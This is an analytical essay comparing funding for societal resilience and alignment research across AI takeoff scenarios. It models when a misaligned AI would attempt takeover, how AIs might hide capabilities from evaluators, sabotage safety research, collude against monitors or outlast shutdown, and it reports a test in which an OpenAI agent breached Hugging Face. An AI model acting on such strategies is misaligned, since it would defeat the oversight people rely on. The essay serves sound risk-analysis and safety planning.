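# How AI takeoff speed and capability decide what societal resilience is worth compared with alignment research

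## What is being compared, and in which AI scenarios?

Advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because its operators lose control of it. Philanthropists, companies and governments spend money to reduce that risk, and alignment research and resilience are two of their options. Alignment research is work to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, so that dangerous systems do not arise. Resilience is society's ability to withstand, contain and recover from a catastrophe. Secure software, disease defences, and backup food and power all add to it.

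A funder has to decide how to divide its budget between societal resilience and alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of the AI company OpenAI, faced a version of this choice in 2026. In March the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would become head of "AI resilience", as Business Today (2026) reported. Zaremba later wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the early OpenAI team had expected a good outcome to depend mainly on solving the technical alignment problem, and that the Foundation now sees alignment as only part of what is needed. The Foundation was then finalising more than $130 million in grants. But Zaremba's category includes alignment science and even the effects of AI on young people, so the $130 million can't be read as spending on resilience in the narrower sense. Because "AI resilience" of this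 kind includes alignment research, the two can't be compared as separate options.

### What the money buys

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort resilience measures by whether they help resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to it. For example, regular checks for software flaws help an organisation resist a cyberattack. Dividing its network into segments helps it absorb an attack, because it can shut down the infected part while backup systems carry on with critical work. Offline backups help it recover, and incident reports help others adapt.

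Actual projects vary greatly in size. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised AI tools, training, technical support and partnerships to help the people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). In May 2026, it announced wider access to a specialised model for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). A much smaller grant of $156,770, from the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, went to a Washington think tank to study how the US government could detect and contain dangerous AI systems (*Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*).

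Alignment research ranges from everyday engineering to pure mathematics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an established technique, people rate a model's outputs and developers use the ratings as a reward signal in further training. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model and why it produced a particular output. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants to specify safety properties in advance and design systems whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

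The startup Resolution's work is even further from any product. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that one of Resolution's researchers directed AI agents that turned a result from geometry, the resolution of singularities, into about 600,000 lines of computer-checkable proof. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in AI usage. Resolution wants the result because it bears on how models generalise to inputs that were not in their training data. This matters for alignment because a model can learn a goal that fits all of its training data and still pursue the wrong thing in other situations.

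Alignment research, as defined here, tries to make AI do what its developers intend, and developers can intend harmful things. An AI that does what a reckless developer intends counts as a success for alignment but may still be a problem for everyone else.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Safety engineers speak of defence in depth when a system has several safeguards, so that the failure of any one of them is not fatal. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea to threats to the whole species and distinguish three successive layers:

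- Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all.
- Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe, once under way, grows into a global one.
- Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in human extinction.

A threat must get through every layer to cause extinction, so the probability that it does is the product of each layer's probability of failing once the earlier layers have failed.

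Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* applies the scheme to AI. Prevention means stopping a dangerous system from being deployed. Response means stopping a deployed system from gaining widespread power, and resilience means stopping a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Alignment research is only one kind of prevention. Evaluation and governance work can keep a dangerous model off the market without making any model better aligned, and a funder might reasonably prefer it to both alignment research and resilience. For example, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* lists five grants worth over $1 million in all. The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI to test whether AI models manipulate their users, and the others also paid for evaluation or governance.

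"Resilience" is harder to define because it has two senses. As the name of a layer, it covers only what happens after a catastrophe has become global. But the measures that Founders Pledge groups under resilience include shutdown mechanisms and containment plans, which apply earlier, while an AI is still gaining power. The broad sense (to withstand, contain and recover) covers both the response layer and the resilience layer. It is more useful for a funder because it separates everything that helps once prevention has failed from alignment research, which is part of prevention.

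The two overlap somewhat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that one activity may help at several stages. An interpretability tool that exposes a deceptive model before release could also help to catch one afterwards. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder to begin, which looks like prevention, but Bengio and colleagues count it as resilience.

### Takeoff speed, decisive advantage and the takeover threshold

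How much resilience work or alignment research can achieve depends on the AI that society ends up facing. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Speed in this sense doesn't depend on when the takeoff starts, so one that begins in 2060 can still be fast.

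Cotton-Barratt and Ord also allow a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The two endpoints can be far apart in time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish what AI is technically able to do from its deployment and from the transformation of society. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, against 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are now outdated, but the 69-year gap still illustrates how much longer forecasters may expect adoption to take than invention. The term "takeoff speed" is best reserved for the growth of AI's abilities, since an AI that intends harm need not wait for the economy to adopt it.

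Decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means a lead in power large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. A company, a state or an AI acting for itself could hold such a lead. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how strong the opposition is. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues similarly that a very advanced AI might overwhelm rival developers who have only current systems, yet give no decisive advantage over rivals who are slightly behind.

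The takeover threshold is the level of capability at which an AI could disempower humanity, given the defences in place. Founders Pledge describes resilience work as raising this threshold. The measures it lists are varied:

- reliable ways to disconnect or deactivate a dangerous system, and clear plans for when to use them;
- training for key officials to withstand bribery, blackmail and manipulation by an AI;
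- a ban on advanced AI in nuclear weapons control and critical infrastructure;
- fixes for weaknesses, such as poor pandemic defences, that a hostile AI might exploit;
- incentives for a misaligned AI to cooperate, perhaps a guaranteed share of resources;
- general disaster preparedness.

In this picture, an AI could take over if its capability passed a certain threshold. Alignment research does not change the threshold, but aims to ensure that a system that passes it does not have the goal of taking over. Resilience work aims to raise the threshold so high that no system passes it, or at least to delay when one does.

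### Three scenario bands

How fast AI takes off and how powerful it becomes are separate variables. A slow takeoff can still end with one party far ahead of everyone else, as Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Kokotajlo's "soft" takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, which would compress a century of change into one to ten years. In a later post, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of the key arguments had an important flaw and offered a revised view. The possibility does not depend on that argument, because the definition of a slow takeoff does not rule out a decisive lead at the end of it.

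Conversely, a system far below the takeover threshold can go wrong without warning. In a July 2026 test, an OpenAI agent breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The breach did not require superintelligence or a decisive advantage.

Takeoff speed and AI capability can combine to produce too many possible futures to assess one by one. A scenario band is a group of futures similar enough in both to model as a single case. Three bands cover most of the possible futures.

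| Scenario band | Takeoff speed | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff with decisive strategic advantage | Days to months | One superintelligence, far above the takeover threshold |
| Slow takeoff with several capable systems | Years or decades | Several strong systems, none with a decisive lead over the rest |
| Limited rogue AI | Any, including no takeoff yet | Able to do serious harm, but below the takeover threshold |

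A limited rogue AI acts outside human control and can do serious harm, possibly including a great many deaths, but people could still contain it. "Limited" describes its power relative to the defences.

The bands don't cover every scenario. A slow takeoff that ends in a decisive advantage falls between the top two bands, as does a fast takeoff in which several rival systems advance together. A single future can also pass through more than one band, because a limited rogue AI might appear years before any takeoff. Anyone who assigns a probability to each band therefore has to classify futures by the event that threatens catastrophe, to avoid counting the same future twice. The bands also exclude human misuse, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to design a pathogen, although many of the same defences would work against such an attack.

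### Catastrophes that do not involve AI

Resilience also helps in disasters that have nothing to do with AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss an asteroid that throws up enough dust to prevent farming for years, and a false alarm that sets off a nuclear war and then a nuclear winter. Food that does not depend on sunlight would help in either case. A severe solar storm could damage electricity grids over a wide area, and backup power would help then just as it would after a cyberattack. Resilience would also help in natural pandemics.

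These benefits need a separate count, based on what caused the disaster. A nuclear war counts as an AI disaster if a rogue AI provokes it, but not if a faulty radar does, even if the same food stocks feed the survivors of both. A funder concerned with every kind of catastrophe should add the two totals, while one concerned only with AI risk should use only the AI total. Quoting the combined total as the value of resilience against AI would be misleading, since most of it might come from volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars that AI did not cause.

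### The value of the next dollar

Funders usually decide where to put the next grant rather than whether a whole field should exist. The relevant measure is therefore marginal value, which is the risk reduction from the next dollar spent. Ranking options by their average risk reduction per dollar can give a different order.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that field A has spent $1 billion and cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Its first $100 million cut the risk by 1 point, and its latest $100 million cut it by 0.05. Field B has spent $100 million and cut the risk by 0.1 points, and another $100 million would cut it by 0.08. On average, A has achieved twice as much per dollar, but the next $100 million should go to B because it would cut the risk by at most 0.05 points in A.

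The reason is diminishing returns. People tend to do the cheapest and most effective things first, so each further dollar in a field usually achieves less than the one before. Marginal value therefore depends on what everybody else is spending. A donor who considered funding hospital cybersecurity in August 2026 had to reconsider in September, when OpenAI announced its $1 billion. The same grant might now duplicate work that OpenAI will pay for anyway, or it might reach hospitals that could not otherwise use the new tools.

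Marginal value also depends on what counts as risk. A vaccine stockpile that saves a billion lives in a pandemic with many survivors may barely change the probability of extinction. A funder can rank two options only after choosing one measure, such as lives saved or extinction risk, and applying it to both.

The next dollar can reduce risk by different amounts in different scenario bands. To get one figure for alignment research and one for resilience, a funder multiplies the risk reduction in each band by the probability of that band and adds up the results. If the two kinds of work do best in different bands, there may be a break-even probability for a given band, at which the two figures are equal. The better use of the next dollar changes from one kind of work to the other when the band's probability crosses that value.

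## Why do speed and capability determine what resilience buys?

A simple model shows why the same defences can be valuable in one scenario band and nearly useless in another. It is an illustration with invented numbers, which nobody has fitted to data. In each band, the risk of an AI takeover is the product of two probabilities:

*risk of takeover = chance that a misaligned AI attempts a takeover × chance that the attempt succeeds*

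Alignment research makes an AI less likely to try to cause a catastrophe, while resilience makes such an attempt less likely to succeed. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) already divided the risk in a similar way, separating the step at which an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage from the step at which it uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe.

The risk is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, so work that lowers one chance is worth more when the other is high. Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of happening and a 90% chance of succeeding, so the risk is 18%. Lowering the chance of an attempt by one percentage point removes 0.9 points of risk, while lowering the chance of success by one point removes only 0.2. If an attempt is instead 60% likely but has only a 5% chance of success, the same reductions remove 0.05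 and 0.6 points, respectively.

These calculations assume that the same money would lower either the chance of an attempt or the chance of its success by one percentage point, which may well be false. The risk falls by a tenth if alignment research cuts the chance of an attempt by a tenth, or if resilience cuts the chance of success by a tenth. So the ranking depends on which can make the larger proportional cut for the same money. How much resilience can cut depends heavily on how capable the AI is.

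### Capability and the threshold

In the model, an attempt succeeds if the AI's capability exceeds the takeover threshold. Nobody knows how capable the AI will be when it makes its attempt, so we assume its capability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). We also assume that resilience work raises the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation.

| Mean capability, relative to the old threshold | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Fall |
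|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| Equal | 50% | 40.1% | 9.9 points |
| 2 standard deviations above | 97.7% | 96.0% | 1.7 points |
| 5 standard deviations above | 99.99997% | 99.99990% | Less than one in a million |

The higher threshold changes the outcome only if the AI's capability lands between the old threshold and the new one. When the mean capability equals the old threshold, this happens about one time in ten. When the mean is five standard deviations above the old threshold, it almost never happens, because even an unusually weak AI would clear both thresholds. Against a weak AI, the same work nearly halves the AI's chance of success, but that chance was already small.

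The figure for the strongest AI depends on being very confident about its capability. If the uncertainty is twice as wide, the mean is only 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold, and the same resilience work raises the threshold by an eighth of a standard deviation. The chance of success then falls by about a quarter of a percentage point, more than 3,000 times as much as before but still far less than when capability and threshold are evenly matched.

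### Speed and the time a higher threshold buys

As AI capability grows, raising the capability needed for a takeover gives people more time before an AI passes that threshold. The extra time equals the rise in the threshold divided by the rate at which capability grows. If resilience work doubles the capability a takeover requires, people gain a year when capability doubles every year and a month when it doubles every month.

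The time gained by raising the threshold depends on the growth rate at the threshold, which may differ from the average over the whole takeoff. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Raising the threshold by one doubling gains six months if it is the second doubling, but only about three weeks if it is the fifth.

Speed also affects how far past the threshold an AI is by the time it acts. Suppose defences have raised the threshold by one doubling of capability, and an AI makes its attempt six months after capability passes the old threshold. If capability doubles yearly, the AI is half a doubling above the old threshold, and the defences would defeat it. If capability doubles monthly, the AI is six doublings above, and the same defences would fail. A fast takeoff therefore tends to put society in the bottom row of the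 table.

Defences can improve during the takeoff too. Suppose capability starts four doublings below the threshold, and continuing resilience work raises the threshold by half a doubling a year. If capability doubles every year, the AI reaches the threshold in eight years instead of four. If capability doubles every month, the same work delays the AI by about five days. If the threshold rises at least as fast as capability, the AI never reaches it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research described the hope that the risk of takeover could fall over time if countermeasures improved faster than the AIs did, but warned that capabilities might grow too quickly for that.

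### When would an AI choose to act?

The calculations so far assume a fixed time for the attempt, but a capable AI could choose when to act. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a hostile AI might spend years or decades gathering resources, knowledge and influence before showing any open hostility. An AI with no deadline could wait until it was safely past the threshold, wherever that was. Resilience would then delay the attempt without making it any less likely to succeed.

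A delay of this kind helps only if people use it, for example to solve the alignment problem or to replace the AI with a safer one. In a working paper, Bostrom (2026) finds that, under many assumptions, it is best to move quickly to human-level AI and then deliberately pause for a short time before full deployment, but that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

People might not know that they had a delay to use. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans evaluating an AI to decide whether to halt it. In the model, highly capable AIs hide their capability whenever they expect to gain more by staying in operation than they lose by hiding, given the chance that evaluators catch them. Aligned AIs that value staying in operation do this too, so concealment is not evidence of misalignment. Evaluators could then learn little from a low test score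 about how close the AI was to the threshold.

The AI would have to weigh its improving odds against the risks of waiting. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that further training might change the AI's goals, or that its developer might abandon it for a newer model. Greenblatt, speaking to 80,000 Hours, adds that an AI might also act early because of the threat from rival AIs, because humans might organise a strong response, or out of impatience.

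How much this matters depends on the risk of replacement. Suppose an AI starts well below the threshold and its capability grows by one standard deviation a year. It picks the moment that gives it the best chance of taking over, counting the risk that its developer replaces it first. If that risk is 1% a year, the AI should wait until an attempt has about a 99.7% chance of success, but if it is 50% a year, the AI should make its attempt once the chance of success reaches about 57%.

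If the threshold rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, as before, each AI should wait three months longer and then attempt a takeover at the same odds. The higher threshold helps only because the developer might replace the AI during those three months. Relative to its previous value, the overall chance of a takeover falls by about 0.25% for the patient AI and about 16% for the hurried one. An AI whose developer will retrain it tomorrow cannot wait for better odds, so if its expected capability equals the original threshold, its chance of success drops from 50% to 40%.

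Resilience is worth more against a misaligned AI that must act before it is replaced, provided that its replacement is safer. If the developer replaces it with another misaligned AI that shares its goals, the first AI loses nothing by waiting, and the danger remains.

An early attempt that fails can also help the defenders. Greenblatt hopes to put AIs in a position where they must either make an early attempt or let people get enough safety work out of them. Developers who caught an early attempt could study it and use it to persuade others that the danger was real.

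### Would an early AI attempt a takeover at all?

An AI that expects its developer to replace it may still decide that a takeover is not worth trying. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. If such an AI expected its successor to share its goals or reward its help, it might quietly sabotage safety research so that the successor could take over. Or it might accept a deal to reveal its misalignment and help with safety work in return for money held on its behalf. Resilience that rules out an early takeover could push an AI towards either course, and sabotage would make alignment research less effective.

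The two factors in the risk formula are therefore connected. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith observes that classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI could take over very easily. If success is uncertain, the AI also has to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do by peaceful means. Defences that lower its odds of success may then stop it from trying.

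A formal model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) helps to show how large this deterrent effect could be. In the model, an AI earns a constant reward at every time step but faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown at each one. It can end that danger by seizing control, but doing so involves a one-off loss of reward. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and the AI values each step at 99% of the one before, seizing control is worthwhile when the loss is below about 49 steps' reward. With a 10% chance of shutdown, that threshold rises to about 90 steps' reward.

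Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, so resilience cannot lower the AI's chance of success. But it is easy to add a chance of failure. If a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown and the attempt itself carries no penalty, the AI should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above about 51% for a shutdown risk of 1% per step, or above about 9% for a risk of 10%. Defences that kept its chance of success below that threshold would prevent the attempt.

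This creates a trade-off for shutdown mechanisms. A reliable off-switch makes a takeover harder, but an AI that expects to be shut down has less to lose by attempting one. Better network security or disease defences lower the AI's chance of success without giving it the same reason to hurry.

Research on war suggests that speed matters here too. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the idea that fighting destroys resources, so two sides that agree about their chances of winning should usually prefer a bargain. A rapid shift in power can prevent a bargain, because the declining side cannot trust the rising side to keep to the terms later. Humans might attack or shut down an AI while they still could, and the AI might anticipate this and strike first. An AI model about to be replaced by a stronger successor could itself be the declining side.

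Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger AI would risk little by fighting. Deterrence has the same limit as the threshold calculation, in that defences make the most difference when the two sides are fairly evenly matched.

All of this assumes a fairly rational AI. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* expects some of the earliest systems capable of a takeover to break out too soon and others to wait too long. Resilience would matter most against those that moved too soon.

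### What the model leaves out

Fast progress could make AIs both more likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to succeed. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that developers currently find bad behaviour in tests, trace it to something in training and correct it. Greenblatt expects this to break down when AIs recognise the tests and people no longer understand the AIs' work. The risk formula still works if both chances rise together, but a funder who changes the chance of success between scenarios also has to change the chance of an attempt.

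A single threshold is also a simplification, because an AI could attack in several ways that require different levels of skill, such as disabling power grids, designing a pathogen or manipulating a government. Suppose the AI can try three routes to takeover, each with an independent 20% chance of success. Its overall chance is 49%, and closing one route reduces it to 36%. With ten such routes, closing one reduces the chance only from 89% to 87%. If the AI could try only one route, it would look for the weakest defence, and money spent on the other defences would be wasted.

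The threshold also does not always rise. Greenblatt describes a scenario in which rival states build large autonomous armies to compete, and the AIs running those armies use them to seize power. The AIs would not need very superhuman abilities, because governments would already have given them the weapons. An off-switch might not help much, since it would have to resist tampering by the AIs and still respond to a signal they could not block.

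Defences that rely on other AIs can also weaken if misaligned AIs spread among the monitors. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models a population in which some AIs monitor the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fully aligned monitors catch 80% of misaligned AIs and remove half of the resources of each one they catch, so that misaligned AIs lose 40% of their resources on average. Aligned AIs give up 30% of theirs to care for humans, so misaligned AIs are worse off at first. But as misaligned AIs spread among the monitors, detection gets worse, and once they make up more than a quarter of the population, their average loss drops below 30%. They then have the advantage and take over the population.

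Finally, the model counts only successful takeovers. It excludes a failed attempt that kills ten million people and a pandemic caused by a rogue AI that wasn't trying to take control, so it also excludes any lives that resilience would save in those cases.

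## Is resilience really worthless against a fast takeoff?

In the bell-curve model, better defences make almost no difference against an AI far above the takeover threshold. Many people who expect a fast takeoff hold a similar view without relying on a model. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher who expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years, writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems, and adds that other measures may reduce the risk, though not to an acceptable level. Resilience could therefore still do some good, since a measure can be worth taking even if it falls far short of making the world safe.

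A stronger claim is that resilience achieves almost nothing if a takeoff of days to months leaves one superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage. The case for it has four premises:

1. Defences take longer to build than the takeoff lasts.
2. A superintelligence can find a way to attack that nobody has defended against.
3. The best defensive technology would come from the same misaligned AIs that people need protection from.
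4. By the time those AIs attack, companies and governments already trust them.

### Which premises depend on speed, and which on capability?

Only the premise about building time depends purely on speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people would have to respond far faster than their institutions can handle, with no time for slow trial and error. But this rules out only the defences that people start building during the takeoff. An air filter that a hospital installed in 2026 works just as well however fast AI improves in 2028. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the US think tank RAND, concludes that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives, which is a reason to spend on resilience early rather than not at all.

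The premise about undefended routes depends on how capable the AI is. Astral Codex Ten (2025), a blog, illustrates this with a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans because it is up a tree. The chimpanzee can't foresee ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, so it can't prepare for them. A superintelligence that took thirty years to arrive would have the same advantage over people, although weaker AIs might have revealed some of its methods by then.

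Whether the best defensive technology comes from misaligned AIs depends on how far ahead those AIs are, which depends on both takeoff speed and capability. If an independent, aligned AI is nearly as strong, defenders can ask it for help.

Whether an AI is trusted depends partly on human decisions. An AI needs some skill at deception to pass its developers' tests, and a fast takeoff gives the developers less time to catch the deception. But a government can still refuse to give control of its army to a system that has existed for three months.

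### How a short lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains why a fast takeoff might leave the leading project without a strong rival. As Katja Grace summarises the argument in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of its rivals, and a faster takeoff widens its lead. In some historical technology races, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. If progress accelerates during the takeoff, a rival that starts only slightly later could still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence.

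Suppose a rival is six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the rival has about 71% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the rival has one sixty-fourth. Either way, the ratio stays the same as long as the growth rate does. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that faster-than-exponential growth would increase the leader's relative advantage. In Buterin's worst case, one developer discovers a sudden leap and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else can.

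Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Grace's post, thought such a lead was conceivable but unlikely. New technologies usually spread, partly because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A company spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold rise to reach the same output.

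In *Option control*, Carlsmith names a hypothesis behind much of this debate, which is that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, the value of resilience depends on whether such an agent exists and whose side it is on.

### Buterin's case for defence

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, a fictional US company called OpenBrain wrongly concludes in late 2027 that its superhuman AIs are aligned. An AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

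In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin disputes the scenario's ending, setting aside whether AI will advance as fast as the scenario describes. In it, people have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet their defences barely improve. Buterin thinks this is inconsistent, because if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

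Against disease, Buterin proposes cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. His rough guess is that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each carrier of a disease would otherwise infect 17 people, each would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out.

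But this works only where people have all three protections. If half of all infections happen in places without them, transmission falls by a factor of 1.9. If a tenth do, it falls by a factor of about 7. Much of the benefit therefore comes at the end of a worldwide rollout, and a fast takeoff might not leave time to finish one.

Buterin also expects defenders to win at computer security eventually. If everyone has AI tools for finding software flaws, developers can run them before release and fix the flaws that matter. But in the short term, an attacker with sole use of a superintelligent flaw-finder would find many. Buterin adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 2,400 times human speed, can't produce secure code, then superintelligence may be much less powerful than the scenario suggests.

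To resist manipulation, people would use loyal AI assistants running on their own devices. A minister who heard a brilliant argument from Consensus-1 could ask their assistant, a slightly weaker AI, to check it. Buterin doubts everyone could have one in time, but thinks the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions could.

All of this holds only if Consensus-1 doesn't control the local authorities that run physical security, can't disable their defences by hacking, and hasn't persuaded everyone that defences are unnecessary. Even then, Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory for humans. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose.

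### Is a six-month lead too much?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments. Kokotajlo conceded that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that an aligned rival AI working with a technology company could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But Kokotajlo doubts that such a rival would exist, because companies would probably have merged or gone out of business by then, and a six-month lead is probably too big to overcome at the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier. However, at least one would still need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo expects the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

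Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay for defenders seems fine. Installing or taking over physical infrastructure across the world takes years, so a defender who starts six months late still has most of that time.

Davidson and Kokotajlo seem to be thinking about different kinds of lead. Suppose an attacker and a defender build equipment at the same steady rate, and the defender starts six months late. Three years after the attacker started, the defender has 83% as much equipment. But if AI capability doubles every month, the defender's AI always has one sixty-fourth of the attacker's capability. Davidson's argument works if the amount of equipment decides the outcome, but fails if the stronger AI finds a strategy that the weaker one missed, which is one of the ways Kokotajlo expects the defenders to lose.

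The physical delay may also affect the two sides unequally. An AI that plans to win with a robot army has to build it first, and people may notice. But if it plans to use a disease, it has much less to build, while the defenders have to protect buildings all over the world.

Kokotajlo also doubts that preventing a sudden knockout would be enough. Good defences might do that, and Kokotajlo admits that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But a country such as France could have a power grid and networks that no AI can hack and still lose a war to a huge force of robots and drones from factories in the United States and China.

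Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less about this scenario band than their exchange suggests. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else comes close to keeping up, which is roughly how this band is defined. He mainly argues that a fast takeoff need not end that way, particularly if governments and companies keep strong AI spread across several actors. If he is right, a funder should consider this band less likely, but resilience is worth no more within it.

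### Who would build the defences?

Abram Demski raised a different objection. In AI 2027, all the defensive technology would come from AIs, and the best AIs belong to a single coalition. Those AIs could fail to produce any technology that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Having more AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

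Davidson thought people might catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defence projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI left out, the omission would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back.

In reply, Kokotajlo compared OpenBrain's staff to the public today. Outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI might do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and Kokotajlo thinks it quite plausible that OpenAI is doing none of them. Even then, most people wouldn't conclude that OpenAI was malicious, because they disagree about what it should do. A misaligned AI could likewise make a show of funding impressive defence projects while avoiding those that would stop it.

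Lukas Finnveden expected united pressure from OpenBrain's employees to substantially affect the AIs, much as pressure from the government and most of civil society would affect OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted strong defences, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and perhaps a few suspicious junior employees.

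Sabotage therefore depends heavily on trust, because it is easier to withhold a useful defence from people who aren't checking for gaps. Davidson's test can reveal only ideas that human experts could have, so it would probably work better for air filters and backup power than for a branch of science that humans haven't discovered.

The dates in AI 2027 also suggest that trust matters more than time. More than two years pass between OpenBrain's mistaken verdict in late 2027 and the attack in mid-2030. Governments with advanced technology could do a lot in that time if they were suspicious, but in the scenario they aren't.

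### Would misaligned AIs work together?

Having several superintelligences helps defenders only if the AIs don't all side against humanity. Finnveden thinks that if all of them were misaligned, they would probably be motivated and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Grace noted in 2014 that an extremely capable AI might have no decisive advantage because different owners control its copies. That protection disappears if the copies cooperate against their owners.

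Davidson asked why every AI would make a deal with the other AIs and none with humans. A single defector could expose the rest. Humans could offer the defector a reward through legal institutions they already intend to uphold, while AIs planning to break the law have less reason to believe one another's promises.

Finnveden supports offering such deals but doesn't expect them to reliably prevent a takeover. People probably wouldn't offer a large share of all future resources, and an AI that wanted that much might refuse a smaller offer. Once AIs passed some level of capability, people also couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson replied that an AI with more modest goals might accept much less, but agreed that humans might well fail to pursue useful deals.

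An aligned AI would be a more dependable ally than a misaligned one that people had bribed. Davidson noted that, on Buterin's view, people should be much happier about a world in which just one company solves alignment. That company's AI could design defences against the others. A funder who wants resilience in a fast takeoff may therefore need some alignment research to succeed first.

### Defences based on physical limits

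Buterin's defences mostly need help from a friendly superintelligence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) looks for some that could work without one. It distinguishes incidents in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. To build "resilience to impossible scenarios", experts first list all the circumstances in which people could not regain control. Engineers and regulators then change those circumstances so that recovery becomes extremely costly but possible.

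Gruetzemacher argues that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligence if their systems rest on physical and mathematical constraints that it can't circumvent. For example, robots could have hardware that shuts them down unless equipment under human control regularly renews their authorisation. Large power plants could have manual shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network.

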